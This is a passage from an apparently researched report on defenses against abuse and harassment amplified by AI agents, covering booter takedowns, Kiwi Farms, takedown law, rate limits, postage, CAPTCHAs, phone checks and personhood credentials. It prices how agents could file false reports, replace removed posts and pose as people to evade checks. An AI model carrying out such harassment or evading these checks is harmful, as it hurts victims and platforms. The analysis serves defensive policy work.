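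Supporters of cutting off payments can reply that the rule against counterfeits was much narrower. The card networks' contracts already banned sales that were illegal in the customer's country, a test purchase provided evidence of the sale, and the seller's bank could investigate and contest the complaint. A similar rule against selling denial-of-service attacks, or sexual images of real people made without their consent, would not affect a game about fictional characters.

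The attorneys general went beyond such a narrow rule. Their letter begins by affirming the companies' right to free speech, but it also relies on policies against "harmful content", a phrase that could cover a lot of lawful material. Companies would also find it hard to treat a request from 47 attorneys general as optional.

Even a narrow rule would produce mistakes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue includes face-swapping and clothes-changing tools among those used to make fake nudes, but the fashion industry uses some of the same tools. Freezing the money first and hearing an appeal within days would limit the harm to an innocent seller and keep most of the rule's effect. Booters' PayPal accounts lasted only 7.8 days on average even before the 2014 intervention, so giving each seller a week's notice would have made the intervention nearly useless.

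Payment companies also need to guard against false complaints. An agent that can write a hundred fake reviews of a restaurant can just as easily write a hundred letters to its card processor accusing the restaurant of fraud. If the processor cut off businesses because of such letters, attackers would have a new way to ruin them. Requiring a test purchase before any action would make such attacks much harder.

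## Do takedowns by hosts, platforms and police work?

A takedown can remove a tool that attackers use, a place where they meet, or the abusive material itself. Researchers have measured the effects of the first two well. After police seized the web addresses of booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, attacks fell for about ten weeks in one operation and for about six weeks at most in a later, larger one. Cutting off a harassment forum halved its activity but didn't close it. Researchers know much less about whether removing abusive material helps the people it targets.

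### Seizing booters' web addresses

In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 American authorities seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost an address in December. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects. The researchers hosted the police warning page that visitors to a seized address saw, which let them log every visit. They also followed the booters' Telegram channels and collected four sets of attack records.

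A booter's owner can register a new address and announce it on Telegram. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 returned, half within 42 hours. The median time between registering a new address and having a working site fell from eight hours after the first wave to two after the second.

The two waves were 142 days apart, so a booter that came back after 19 hours was offline for less than 1% of that time. It lost many more visits because customers didn't follow it to its new address. Vu and colleagues report that the new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had nearly the same name. Many customers were not very skilled, and only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or VPN, which would have hidden the visitor's location.

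The next table shows how the number of attacks changed after the first wave. Two of the sources are networks of honeypots, decoy computers that record attackers' attempts to use them. The honeypots detect attacks that exploit UDP, an internet protocol that booters commonly abuse. The security company Netscout also records attacks that use another protocol, TCP. The last column is calculated from the study's statistical model, which allows for the season and the existing trend.

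| Source | Weekly attacks, before and after | Fall estimated by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | 1%, which could be chance |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues put the fall in attacks at 20% to 40%. The booters' own totals are far higher than anyone else's and may be exaggerated, but they would still show a fall if they were always inflated by the same factor. In every source, attacks recovered within about six weeks, and the second wave of takedowns had no clear effect.

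Even six weeks may overstate the effect, because two of the four datasets also show a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Part of the fall in 2022 may therefore have been seasonal. Two booters that accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and small new ones replaced much of the capacity that police had removed.

The seizures did have some lasting effects. Of the booters in the first wave, 23 never returned, and the owners of two openly gave up and offered their addresses and code for sale. On Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, the once-common claim that booters were legal had become much rarer.

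Earlier operations had similarly temporary results. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied five years of attacks up to 2019. After the FBI seized 15 addresses in December 2018, attacks were about a third lower for ten weeks. The longest effect, a 30% drop lasting 13 weeks, followed the October 2016 closure of the Hack Forums section where booters advertised, although this took no booters offline and only made them harder to find.

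Takedowns can also provoke revenge. After police shut down a large booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% worldwide for three weeks, but attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146%. Collier and colleagues attribute the rise to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Botnets have been just as hard to eliminate, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues review. Defenders can cut a botnet off from its operator, but the computers stay infected until someone cleans them. Millions of machines still carried Conficker, one of the largest botnets, years after defenders took over the addresses it used to receive commands. The ransomware group LockBit reappeared a week after an international police operation against it.

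### Warning people who search for an attack

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried to reduce demand instead. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting each country's June 2016 level to 100. In 2017 attacks rose in both, with a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements were running, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1, almost flat. British attacks stayed flat until August, about two months after the campaign ended, and then rose sharply.

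This is good evidence for such a cheap measure, but it comes from one country, and the advertisements were not randomly assigned. They also began shortly after a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for offences connected with vDOS. That sentence is unlikely to explain the whole result, because in the model it is associated with a fall in British attacks that lasted only three weeks. The comparison also depends on British customers mostly attacking British targets. When other European countries copied the campaign, the short-term results were mixed.

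Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked by reaching newcomers who believed that using a booter was legal or harmless. If so, similar warnings might stop some people who search for a "nudify" service after an argument. The warnings would probably do less to deter people who already know the law, like many of the forum users in Medeiros and colleagues' study. They also can't reach someone who already has an agent and so doesn't need to search for a service.

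### Cutting off Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members collect and publish personal information about people they dislike, including many who are transgender, disabled or autistic. Some of the victims have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member swatted a Canadian transgender activist by sending police a false report about her. She started a Twitter campaign to make companies stop serving the forum. The campaign was aimed mainly at Cloudflare, which protects websites against denial-of-service attacks. A site with so many enemies is hard to keep online without such protection, because anyone can pay a booter a few dollars to attack it.

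Cloudflare dropped the forum on September 3, citing an immediate threat to human life. Two replacements, DDoS-Guard and DiamWall, dropped it within two weeks. Several large internet carriers later blocked traffic to it. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) combines all 10.1 million public posts on the forum since 2013 with messages from its Telegram channels, estimates of web traffic, and 11,076 tweets from the campaign, and compares activity before and after September 3. At first the publicity helped the forum. Worldwide searches for it rose sevenfold and visits doubled, though only for a few days. When the forum was offline, members moved to Telegram, and most returned as soon as it was working again. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half.

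| Group | Number before September 3 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core members, who wrote 80% of posts | 5,159 | 49% posted again |
| Casual members | 52,430 | 13% posted again |
| Newcomers | None | 1,488 joined |

Vu and colleagues conclude that the disruption drove away about 87% of casual members. That figure is probably much too high, because it counts everyone who had posted since 2013, including people who had left years before the disruption. The halving of daily activity is better evidence of the effect. Google's software for scoring abusive language scored newcomers' posts as 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as usual in the first two weeks, before they fell back to the same level as everyone else's.

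The forum survived partly because its owner was more persistent than his opponents. The campaign peaked at nearly 900 tweets a day in late August, fell below 100 within a few weeks, and almost stopped after that. The activist declared the forum dead and moved on. Its owner changed suppliers, built his own protection against attacks, and eventually used a hosting company he had founded. Further trouble pushed the forum mainly onto the dark web between May and July 2023.

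One supplier, the Greek organisation Harica, was especially hard to replace because it was one of only two that issued security certificates to dark-web sites. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates, and its support staff received threats. It postponed the decision after receiving a polite message about how few alternatives the forum had. Action at a choke point can therefore depend on individual support staff, whom attackers can also harass.

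Nobody knows whether the disruption protected any victims, because Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum. They doubt that court orders against one supplier at a time would work unless the authorities also arrested or otherwise stopped the people who kept the forum running.

Losing casual members may also matter less now, because one committed member with an AI agent can do much of the searching and messaging that a harassment forum's many members used to share. Closing the forum could still reduce harassment, since it also helps that member choose victims and provides an admiring audience.

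### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act became American law in May 2025. According to Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*, the law immediately made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. It gave platforms until May 19, 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows about.

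According to the National Law Review, a takedown request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that the subject did not consent. Someone else can make the request on the victim's behalf.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rule, first wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It then warned 12 nudify sites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), which gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. The rule alone doesn't stop those sites from making fake nudes, because it applies only after someone has published an image and a victim has asked for its removal. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)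 still encouraged victims to report platforms that missed the deadline.

The threat of a penalty could make takedowns more effective, because platforms have handled similar reports very differently depending on the legal risk. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes research in which X removed AI-generated nudes much faster when people reported them as copyright violations than when they cited its own rule against non-consensual nudity. Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law, though, since a victim may not own the copyright to the photograph used to make the fake.

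*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler, a 38-year-old man from Ohio, received 15 years in September 2026 for crimes that included the Act's new criminal offence. He had sent women threats and sexual images, some of them made with AI, and had posted fake abuse images of local boys. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, so the case doesn't show what sentence the new offence would bring by itself. The case is also discouraging about deterrence, because police had charged him with lesser offences in January and April 2025 and he went on harassing women after each release.

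The Act covers only intimate images, not false accusations or written threats.

### Hiding pages from search engines

When a host refuses to remove a page, a search engine can make it harder to find. This should help most against reputation attacks, because an employer is more likely to search for an applicant's name than to browse a site that publishes accusations. It doesn't stop messages sent directly to the victim, and anyone who has the page's address can still open it.

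Between April and August 2024, the NCA sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its search results. Vu and colleagues report that booters then almost disappeared from search engines, and that the first few pages of results for related searches were mostly news and legal warnings. They didn't separately measure whether this reduced attacks. The long effect of the Hack Forums closure, which also made booters harder to find, suggests that it might have.

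Delisting a booter is simpler than delisting a smear because selling attacks is illegal in most countries, so Google doesn't have to decide whether a claim is true. A copy of a false accusation can also appear at a new address, as happened with a delisted libel site in Bhalerao and McCoy's study.

### Can software recognise abuse written by a model?

Automated detection could remove abuse before the victim sees it. *HateBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested existing hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. The detectors were generally effective but did worse on text from newer models. *HateBench* also showed that an attacker could use software to adjust the wording until most of the text got past a detector.

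Language models have made harassment cheaper to detect. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, a platform could screen a million messages for about $100, assuming 1,000 tokens per message including instructions. A model might also recognise threats that older software would miss because they contain no offensive words.

Much harassment doesn't look hateful, which makes it harder to detect. When Vu and colleagues scored the posts on Kiwi Farms with Google's software, it rated most of them non-toxic, even though the forum existed largely to torment people. A post giving someone's home address can be polite. Software that checks only for toxic language will miss it, but blocking every address would also block party invitations and business listings.

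### When a false report is the attack

Attackers can use removal systems to silence a victim by reporting the victim's posts. False copyright notices can also expose a victim's identity. Under American copyright law, a person can send a counter-notice to get a wrongly removed post restored, but it must include their name and address, and the platform forwards it to whoever complained. An anonymous critic therefore has to choose between losing the post and giving personal details to a possible stalker. Attackers can also use false notices for extortion. In 2019 YouTube sued a man, alleging that he had sent false notices against video makers and demanded money to withdraw them.

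The Take It Down Act may be easier to abuse. The digital rights group EFF argues that it has no protection against bad-faith requests, and that small platforms won't have time to investigate within 48 hours. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers accepts that intimate images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". These are predictions, and don't show how often people have abused the law.

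The financial incentives favour removal. Suppose wrongly removing a post costs a platform $5 in complaints and lost business, while wrongly keeping one costs the maximum penalty of $53,088. The platform then saves money by removing any post with more than about a one-in-10,600 chance of breaking the law. Even if the FTC penalised only one violation in 100, removal would save money whenever that chance was above about 1%.

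Agents make it cheap to file false reports in bulk. In the month-long campaign priced earlier, an agent could write and send a message for about 11 cents. If a report costs the same, 100 reports cost $11. Reviewing them would cost the platform $208, at five minutes per report and $25 an hour. A platform that can't afford this may remove everything reported, or it may ignore most reports, which leaves real victims without help.

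Platforms can't rely on the number of reports, because an attacker can file them from many accounts. Spammers similarly used fake Yahoo accounts to vote that their own messages were not spam. Platforms could give more weight to people whose past reports proved accurate, but a victim reporting abuse for the first time has no such record.

### Why speed matters more when replacements are cheap

An attacker can replace a post that is taken down. Opening a new account and writing a new post costs about $2.34 by hand, based on the figures for the month-long campaign, and about 47 cents with an agent. Both figures include 26 cents for phone verification. The next table shows the cost of keeping one abusive post online for 30 days if the platform closes the account each time it removes a post.

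| Time before removal | Replacements needed | Cost by hand | Cost with an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 hours | 15 | $35 | $7 |
| 10 hours | 72 | $168 | $34 |
| 1 hour | 720 | $1,685 | $338 |

A platform that used to remove posts after 48 hours would now have to remove them within about ten hours to cost the attacker as much as before. The table also understates the agent's advantage, because nobody can replace a post by hand every hour, day and night, for a month. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity suggest that an agent could keep going much longer than a person.

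The victim also has to find and report each replacement. The Take It Down Act's rule on identical copies helps when someone reposts the same picture, but a newly generated fake may need a new request.

Delay matters most for posts that get most of their views soon after publication. If a post's hourly views halve every 12 hours, removing it after 48 hours prevents only 6% of the views it would have received. Removing it after six hours prevents 71%, and after one hour 94%. Vu and colleagues cite research on Facebook which found that delayed removal had little effect because users' attention had already moved on. For an accusation that employers may find for years, removal after two days is nearly as good as removal after an hour, provided that the accusation stays down.

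The same calculation applies when police seize booters' addresses. If a booter needs 42 hours to return, police would have to seize each new address 42 hours after it starts working to keep the booter offline half the time. They carried out only two waves of seizures in five months, far fewer than this would require. PayPal came closer in 2014, when its continuous monitoring kept its service unavailable to booters 63% of the time.

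Fast removal also helps people who make false reports, since it leaves less time to check them. A platform could reduce the damage by hiding a reported post immediately, then reviewing it and either deleting it or quickly restoring it. For intimate images, a few hours of wrongful hiding usually does much less harm than a few hours of exposure. Wrongful hiding can do more harm when the post is a journalist's article the day before an election or a victim's public warning about a stalker, so the same automatic rule shouldn't apply to every kind of complaint.

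## Do rate limits, postage and identity checks work?

Takedowns deal with a message after someone has sent it. A platform can also make sending harder by limiting how much each account sends, charging for delivery, or checking who is opening an account. Most of these measures could ruin a business that depends on sending millions of messages, but they barely affect someone who sends five a day.

### The arithmetic of a sending limit

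If a platform limits how many messages each account can send in a day, an attacker needs

accounts = messages / (daily limit × days an account survives).

A harasser who can send 50 messages a day from each account needs 200 accounts to send 10,000 in one day. At the average prices the University of Cambridge team reported, phone verification for 200 accounts costs $986 in Japan and $52 in the United States, or about half a cent per message at the American price.

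Rate limits work better when the platform also closes accounts quickly. An attacker who spreads the 10,000 messages over ten days needs only 20 accounts if they all stay open, but 200 if the platform closes each one after a day.

The month-long campaign priced earlier involved 150 messages in 30 days, or five a day, which is well within a limit of 50 a day. If the attacker used his 20 accounts one at a time, each lasted a day and a half on average before the platform closed it. Under a limit of one message per account per day, he would need 100 accounts, and the extra 80 would cost about $29 if an agent opened them. But nobody could hold a conversation under that limit. The platform could apply it only to messages between strangers, though a former partner may not count as a stranger.

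### Limiting what one person receives

A limit on how many messages each account can send doesn't protect someone whom many accounts attack at once. If 200 accounts sent the same person 50 messages each, that person could receive 10,000 messages in a day without any account exceeding its limit. If the platform instead delivered at most five messages a day from strangers to any one person, the attacker would gain nothing by buying more accounts.

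A limit of five a day would still let through the whole month-long campaign. A victim could lower the limit to zero for a few weeks, which is a small sacrifice for someone who rarely hears from strangers but a large one for a journalist or a shopkeeper.

An attacker can also deliberately use up the victim's allowance of incoming messages. If 10,000 abusive messages and ten genuine ones arrive on the same day, and the platform delivers five at random, each genuine message has about a one-in-2,000 chance of reaching the victim. The platform could keep the rest in a separate folder, but someone would still have to sort them. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker from sending a false accusation to the victim's employer, friends and neighbours, because each of them receives only one message.

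### Charging postage

Bill Gates has suggested charging a penny or less per email, which most people would hardly notice. At a penny per email, Storm's pharmacy campaign would have cost $3.5 million in postage and brought in $2,732 in orders, but the sender of 150 threats would pay only $1.50. Postage would have to be about $1.33 per message to offset the roughly $200 that an agent saves him. At that rate, anyone who sends 60 ordinary emails a day would pay about $80 a day.

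Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash explain in *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (2004) why a charge sorts messages poorly. It stops messages that are worth little to the sender, including some the recipient would have wanted. It doesn't stop unwanted messages that the sender values highly, which include most threats.

A charge could even make threats more effective. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, model a person who receives n messages and reads φ of them, chosen at random. A sender who gains π from being read will send a message only if

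(φ / n) × π > γ,

where γ is the cost of sending it. When γ rises, the senders with the least to gain drop out. The messages that remain may be better on average, so the recipient may read more of them. This is good news for advertising if the products that earn the most for sellers are also the ones buyers most want. A harasser's gain is the victim's loss, however. Postage would put off people sending idle insults and leave the most determined attackers, whose messages the victim would then be more likely to open.

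Charging for messages seems to reduce unwanted ones but not eliminate them. In 2008 the lowest American rate for bulk post was 13.1 cents an item, yet Anderson and de Palma report that people threw away 46% of bulk mail unopened. In 2012, spam made up less than 1% of text messages in North America and up to 30% in parts of Asia. Texts were cheaper in China than in the United States, which is consistent with the idea that charging reduces spam, but phone companies also differed in how well they filtered spam and how easily they sold anonymous SIM cards.

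Loder and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who had to pay to send email sent fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully. A charge per message had more effect than a flat fee. Recipients didn't take the postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

### Paying with computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders spend computing time on each email instead of money. Under such a scheme, known as proof-of-work, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle before the recipient's computer will accept an email. In hashcash, the best-known version, the puzzle is to find a string of characters that a standard formula turns into a number starting with many zeros. The only way to find one is to try many strings, but checking an answer takes an instant. The string includes the recipient's address and the time, so a spammer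 can't reuse one answer for a million people.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would need to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer would spend about $1 a day running a computer and want to earn another $1 a day in wages from it. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per email, as they once had, the spammer would break even at 2,000 emails a day. The puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds per email to keep the spammer below that number.

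Laurie and Clayton also considered botnets. They supposed that spammers controlled a million infected machines and that the aim was to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email. To meet that aim, each machine would have to be limited to 250 emails a day, so the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

A limit of 250 emails a day could hold up some legitimate senders, even though the average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. Some people send far more than the average, and many switch on their computers just before they send a batch, which leaves little time to solve the puzzles. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. A puzzle hard enough to limit spammers who bought their own computers would have inconvenienced 5% of the customers at their busiest times, and one hard enough to limit spammers who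 used infected computers would have inconvenienced 13%.

Dwork later agreed that infected computers made the idea unusable for email, according to CircleID. Other researchers suggested giving easier puzzles to computers with a good record, because more than 95% of computers that suddenly start sending email are sending spam. That would spare most ordinary users, but it would also favour a harasser who writes from the computer he has used for years.

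Harassers would hardly notice even the harder puzzle. Sending the 150 messages would take about 14 hours of computing, which a machine could do in the background over a month.

### Deposits that the recipient can keep

Loder and colleagues propose an "attention bond", a small deposit that a stranger places with a third party before writing to someone. The recipient sets the amount. After opening the message, the recipient can keep the deposit or do nothing, in which case the sender gets it back. The recipient can also add a sender to a list of people who no longer need to pay.

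If the deposit is φ and the chance of losing it is p, each message costs the sender an extra p × φ on average. With a $1 deposit, a job applicant whose messages annoy one recipient in 20 pays an average of five cents per message and a spammer who annoys nine in ten pays 90 cents, whereas both would pay the same postage.

Bonds suit harassment better than postage because the victim can set the price. Someone receiving threats could raise the deposit to $5 without making email more expensive for anyone else, and 150 messages would then cost the attacker $750. A determined attacker could still pay for five messages, and a victim may not want a stalker's money. The table compares the measures, using the American price for phone verification and Laurie and Clayton's $1 a day for running a computer.

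| Measure | Storm's pharmacy campaign (348 million emails in 26 days) | 10,000 messages in one day | 150 messages to one person in a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of 50 a day per account, if accounts last as long as the campaign | $70,000 | $52 | Nothing extra |
| Postage of one cent | $3.5 million | $100 | $1.50 |
| Puzzle that takes 346 seconds | $1.4 million | $40 | $0.60 |
| Deposit of $1, which every recipient keeps | $348 million | $10,000 | $150 |

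Bonds would also create a new reason to break into accounts. Reiley and Rao warn that a thief could take over someone's account, send thousands of messages from it to himself, and keep the deposits. At the 2010 price of $125 for a thousand infected American computers, a thief who collected one $1 deposit from each would make a profit of $875. *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (Lim, 2008) also argues that infected computers could make the scheme unworkable. Limiting how much each account can pledge in a day would reduce the theft, but stealing a little from each of many accounts could still be profitable.

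Reiley and Rao point out that email also has no built-in way to attach a payment to a message. A single company that runs both a messaging service and a payment system could introduce bonds more easily than the many companies that handle email.

### How the price of passing a CAPTCHA collapsed

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. Websites use it to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk. Spammers responded by hiring people to solve the puzzles. According to Reiley and Rao, the advertised wage for solving a thousand puzzles fell from nearly $10 in 2007 to $1 in 2009, as the work moved from Eastern Europe to India, China and Southeast Asia.

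Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied these services in 2010 as customers and as workers for *Re: CAPTCHAs*. They found that websites could switch to new types of puzzle faster than programmers could write software to solve them, which took time and skill. A program that cost $10,000 to write and got 30% of puzzles right would have to be used 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people at 50 cents per thousand puzzles. One operator of a solving service had tried software and called it "a big waste of time".

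None of this helped websites much, because paid workers could solve any puzzle that customers could. Motoyama and colleagues therefore treat a CAPTCHA as a cost to the attacker. At $1 per thousand, the puzzles for 200 accounts cost 20 cents. Agents don't need to get better at solving CAPTCHAs, since they can already buy each answer for a tenth of a cent. The puzzles also drive away some legitimate users, and probably more when they are harder to read.

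### Phone checks held up better

Phone verification raised the price of an account much more. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014), Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues studied the black market in Google accounts for ten months and bought 4,695 of them. A thousand phone-verified accounts cost $85 to $500, while a thousand unverified accounts at Mail.ru or Yahoo cost $5 to $8. Google disabled 68% of the first batch they bought within a month, so each account that lasted that long effectively cost between 27 cents and $1.56.

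During the study, the price of verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40% after sellers found a supply of free internet phone numbers and no longer had to pay for SIM cards. In January Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each, and the price returned to its earlier level. When Thomas and colleagues bought another batch of accounts in April, the internet phone provider whose numbers were behind 80% of the earlier accounts was behind only 12% of the new ones. Sellers had moved partly to providers the team had not seen before, but they had not found a supply as cheap as the old one.

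The researchers saw the price fall when the check failed and recover after Google repaired it, which is unusually good evidence that the defence raised attackers' costs. It doesn't show how much abuse the higher price prevented.

Google couldn't block every phone company that sellers used without shutting out genuine users. They made up 91% to 99% of sign-ups at seven of the eight companies with the most abusive accounts, and 41% at the eighth, an internet provider. Google's *Verify your account* explains that the company limits how many accounts each number can create, and suggests that people who reach the limit use a friend's or relative's number. This helps families that share a phone, but also gives a harasser with cooperative friends a few more accounts.

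Governments can also raise the price. In April 2025 Britain passed a law against the SIM farms that supply verification codes. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers. But the University of Cambridge team found that sellers based in Russia continued to offer numbers from other countries.

### Rules for bulk email and forwarded messages

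Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users 5,000 or more emails a day to authenticate those emails, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Authentication lets Gmail check that an email really comes from the domain it claims to come from. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the company began rejecting more of the mail that breaks these rules in November 2025.

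In the first year, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice, according to Google figures reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. An earlier rule had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

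These figures show that senders complied, but not that people received less spam, because a spammer can authenticate email from a domain he owns. Valimail also sells email authentication, so it has an interest in presenting the results favourably. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* comes closer to measuring the benefit. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits several new security features, so the sender rules may explain only part of the fall.

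A harasser who sends five emails a day sends a thousandth of the bulk threshold. Authentication helps against one kind of reputation attack, in which someone forges emails from the victim, but it doesn't stop an attacker from opening an account in the victim's name.

WhatsApp restricted forwarding to slow the spread of rumours. After a six-month test, it limited all users in January 2019 to forwarding a message to five chats at once. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), a post the company later updated, says the test "significantly reduced" forwarding. In April 2020, WhatsApp announced a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded more than five times, ITPro's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding to curb spread of 5G myths* reports. The company said that the spread of such messages then fell by 70%, according to Techyes' *WhatsApp says its forwarding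 limits have cut the spread of viral messages*. Only WhatsApp could check that figure, which doesn't measure how many of the messages were false.

In independent simulations, however, the limit of five delayed a false message but did not stop it. Melo, Vieira and colleagues, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tracked images through public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, then modelled the message's spread as if it were an infection. A group could hold 256 people, so one person could still reach up to 1,280 by forwarding a message once to five groups. The Indian groups were also closely connected, with an average of about three steps between any two.

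A delay may still be useful. About 80% of the images that people shared more than once disappeared from the groups within two days, so slowing an image down could mean fewer people see it before interest fades. But Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't Break the Chain* that users could easily get around the restrictions. In about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups, 59% of the copies of images and other media that should have been labelled "forwarded many times" were not.

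Forwarding limits could slow a crowd of people forwarding the same smear, but they would not slow an agent that writes a new version for each recipient, which forwards nothing.

### Requiring a purchase before a review

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) tested whether a check on reviewers reduces false claims about businesses. They compared reviews of the same American hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post a review, and on Expedia, where a reviewer had to have booked at least one night through the site.

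A hotel may get worse reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia because TripAdvisor attracts fussier travellers. To allow for this, the researchers looked at which hotels had the largest gap between the two sites. They expected small independent owners to fake more reviews than large chains, because a chain caught cheating at one hotel could damage the reputation of its others. If so, the neighbours of independent hotels should have more bad reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia.

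The results matched both predictions. Independent hotels had relatively more glowing reviews on TripAdvisor, and hotels next door to them had relatively more bad ones. The researchers estimated that a hotel beside an independent one with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. The average hotel had about 120 TripAdvisor reviews, so six fake ones could noticeably lower its rating.

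The study didn't identify individual fakes, and an unknown difference between the sites' users could explain part of the pattern. But that difference would have to affect the neighbours of independent hotels more than other hotels, which makes this explanation less likely.

If a room costs $100, six fake reviews on Expedia, which requires a booking, cost a rival $600, while on TripAdvisor they take only the time to write them. The booking check should work better against smears than against false praise, because an owner who books his own room gets most of the money back. It also shuts out some honest guests, including those who booked somewhere else, and it wouldn't work for reviews of landlords or employers unless the website could check a lease or a payslip.

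### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A stricter check would let each person open only one account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work without revealing anyone's name. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already enrolled, and gives them a digital credential. Their phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without showing which one.

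A person has a different pseudonym on each website but keeps the same one every time they return to that site. A website can therefore detect a returning banned user, but two websites can't identify a shared user by comparing records. In Adler and colleagues' proposed design, even the issuer can't track how someone uses the credential.

Such a system would raise the cost of an attack. The month-long campaign needs 20 accounts, and the 19 replacements cost about $5 in phone verification. If every account needed a different person, and people rented out their credentials for $30 each, the replacements would cost $570. Sending 10,000 messages in a day through 200 accounts would cost $6,000 instead of $52. The attacker would still have one account of his own, so the credential wouldn't prevent the first threat, but it would make continuing after a ban much harder.

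Adoption of personhood credentials has been limited. World, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues credentials to people after scanning their irises and had enrolled about 12 million by mid-2025. In 2024, privacy regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans. European Union law requires every member country to offer, by the end of 2026, a digital identity wallet that people can use to prove their age or identity online. A wallet isn't automatically a personhood credential, since using one can reveal a person's name to a website and not just that they are human.

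### Identifying agents

Website operators can also ask agents to identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, the company running an agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare can check these signatures for the websites it protects.

A signature tells a website which company is running an agent, which would at least let a victim know where to complain, but it doesn't identify the customer who gave the order. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can also leave out the signature and have the agent pose as a person. Signatures therefore help websites admit trusted agents, but they protect against harassment only if websites also block unsigned software. To do that, websites must distinguish unsigned software from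 people, which again requires CAPTCHAs, phone checks or personhood credentials.

### What identity checks cost people who need anonymity

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year, finding no evidence that it had meaningfully reduced illegal posts. Many people will insult others under their own names, and the rule forced websites to collect the kind of information that harassers look for.

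Personhood credentials would expose less about users, because websites wouldn't need to store their names. But people would have to trust that the issuer had built the system as promised, and a dissident may not trust a government issuer. People without a passport or a recent phone could be shut out altogether.

A limit of one account per person also prevents people from using a second account for safety or privacy. Someone fleeing an abusive partner may need one that the partner doesn't know about, and a gay teenager may want one that classmates can't find. Platforms could let each person have several unconnected accounts, but a harasser would get the same number.

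False reports would also become more dangerous. Someone who loses an account to a hundred false complaints can now open another within minutes. If the ban applied to the person's only credential, it would last until the platform reversed it, and an attacker could silence a critic by paying for the complaints. A controlling partner with access to the victim's phone would not even need to pay for complaints, because they could use the victim's credential to send abuse and let the platform ban the victim.

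## Which intervention point does most against which attacker, and at what cost to others?

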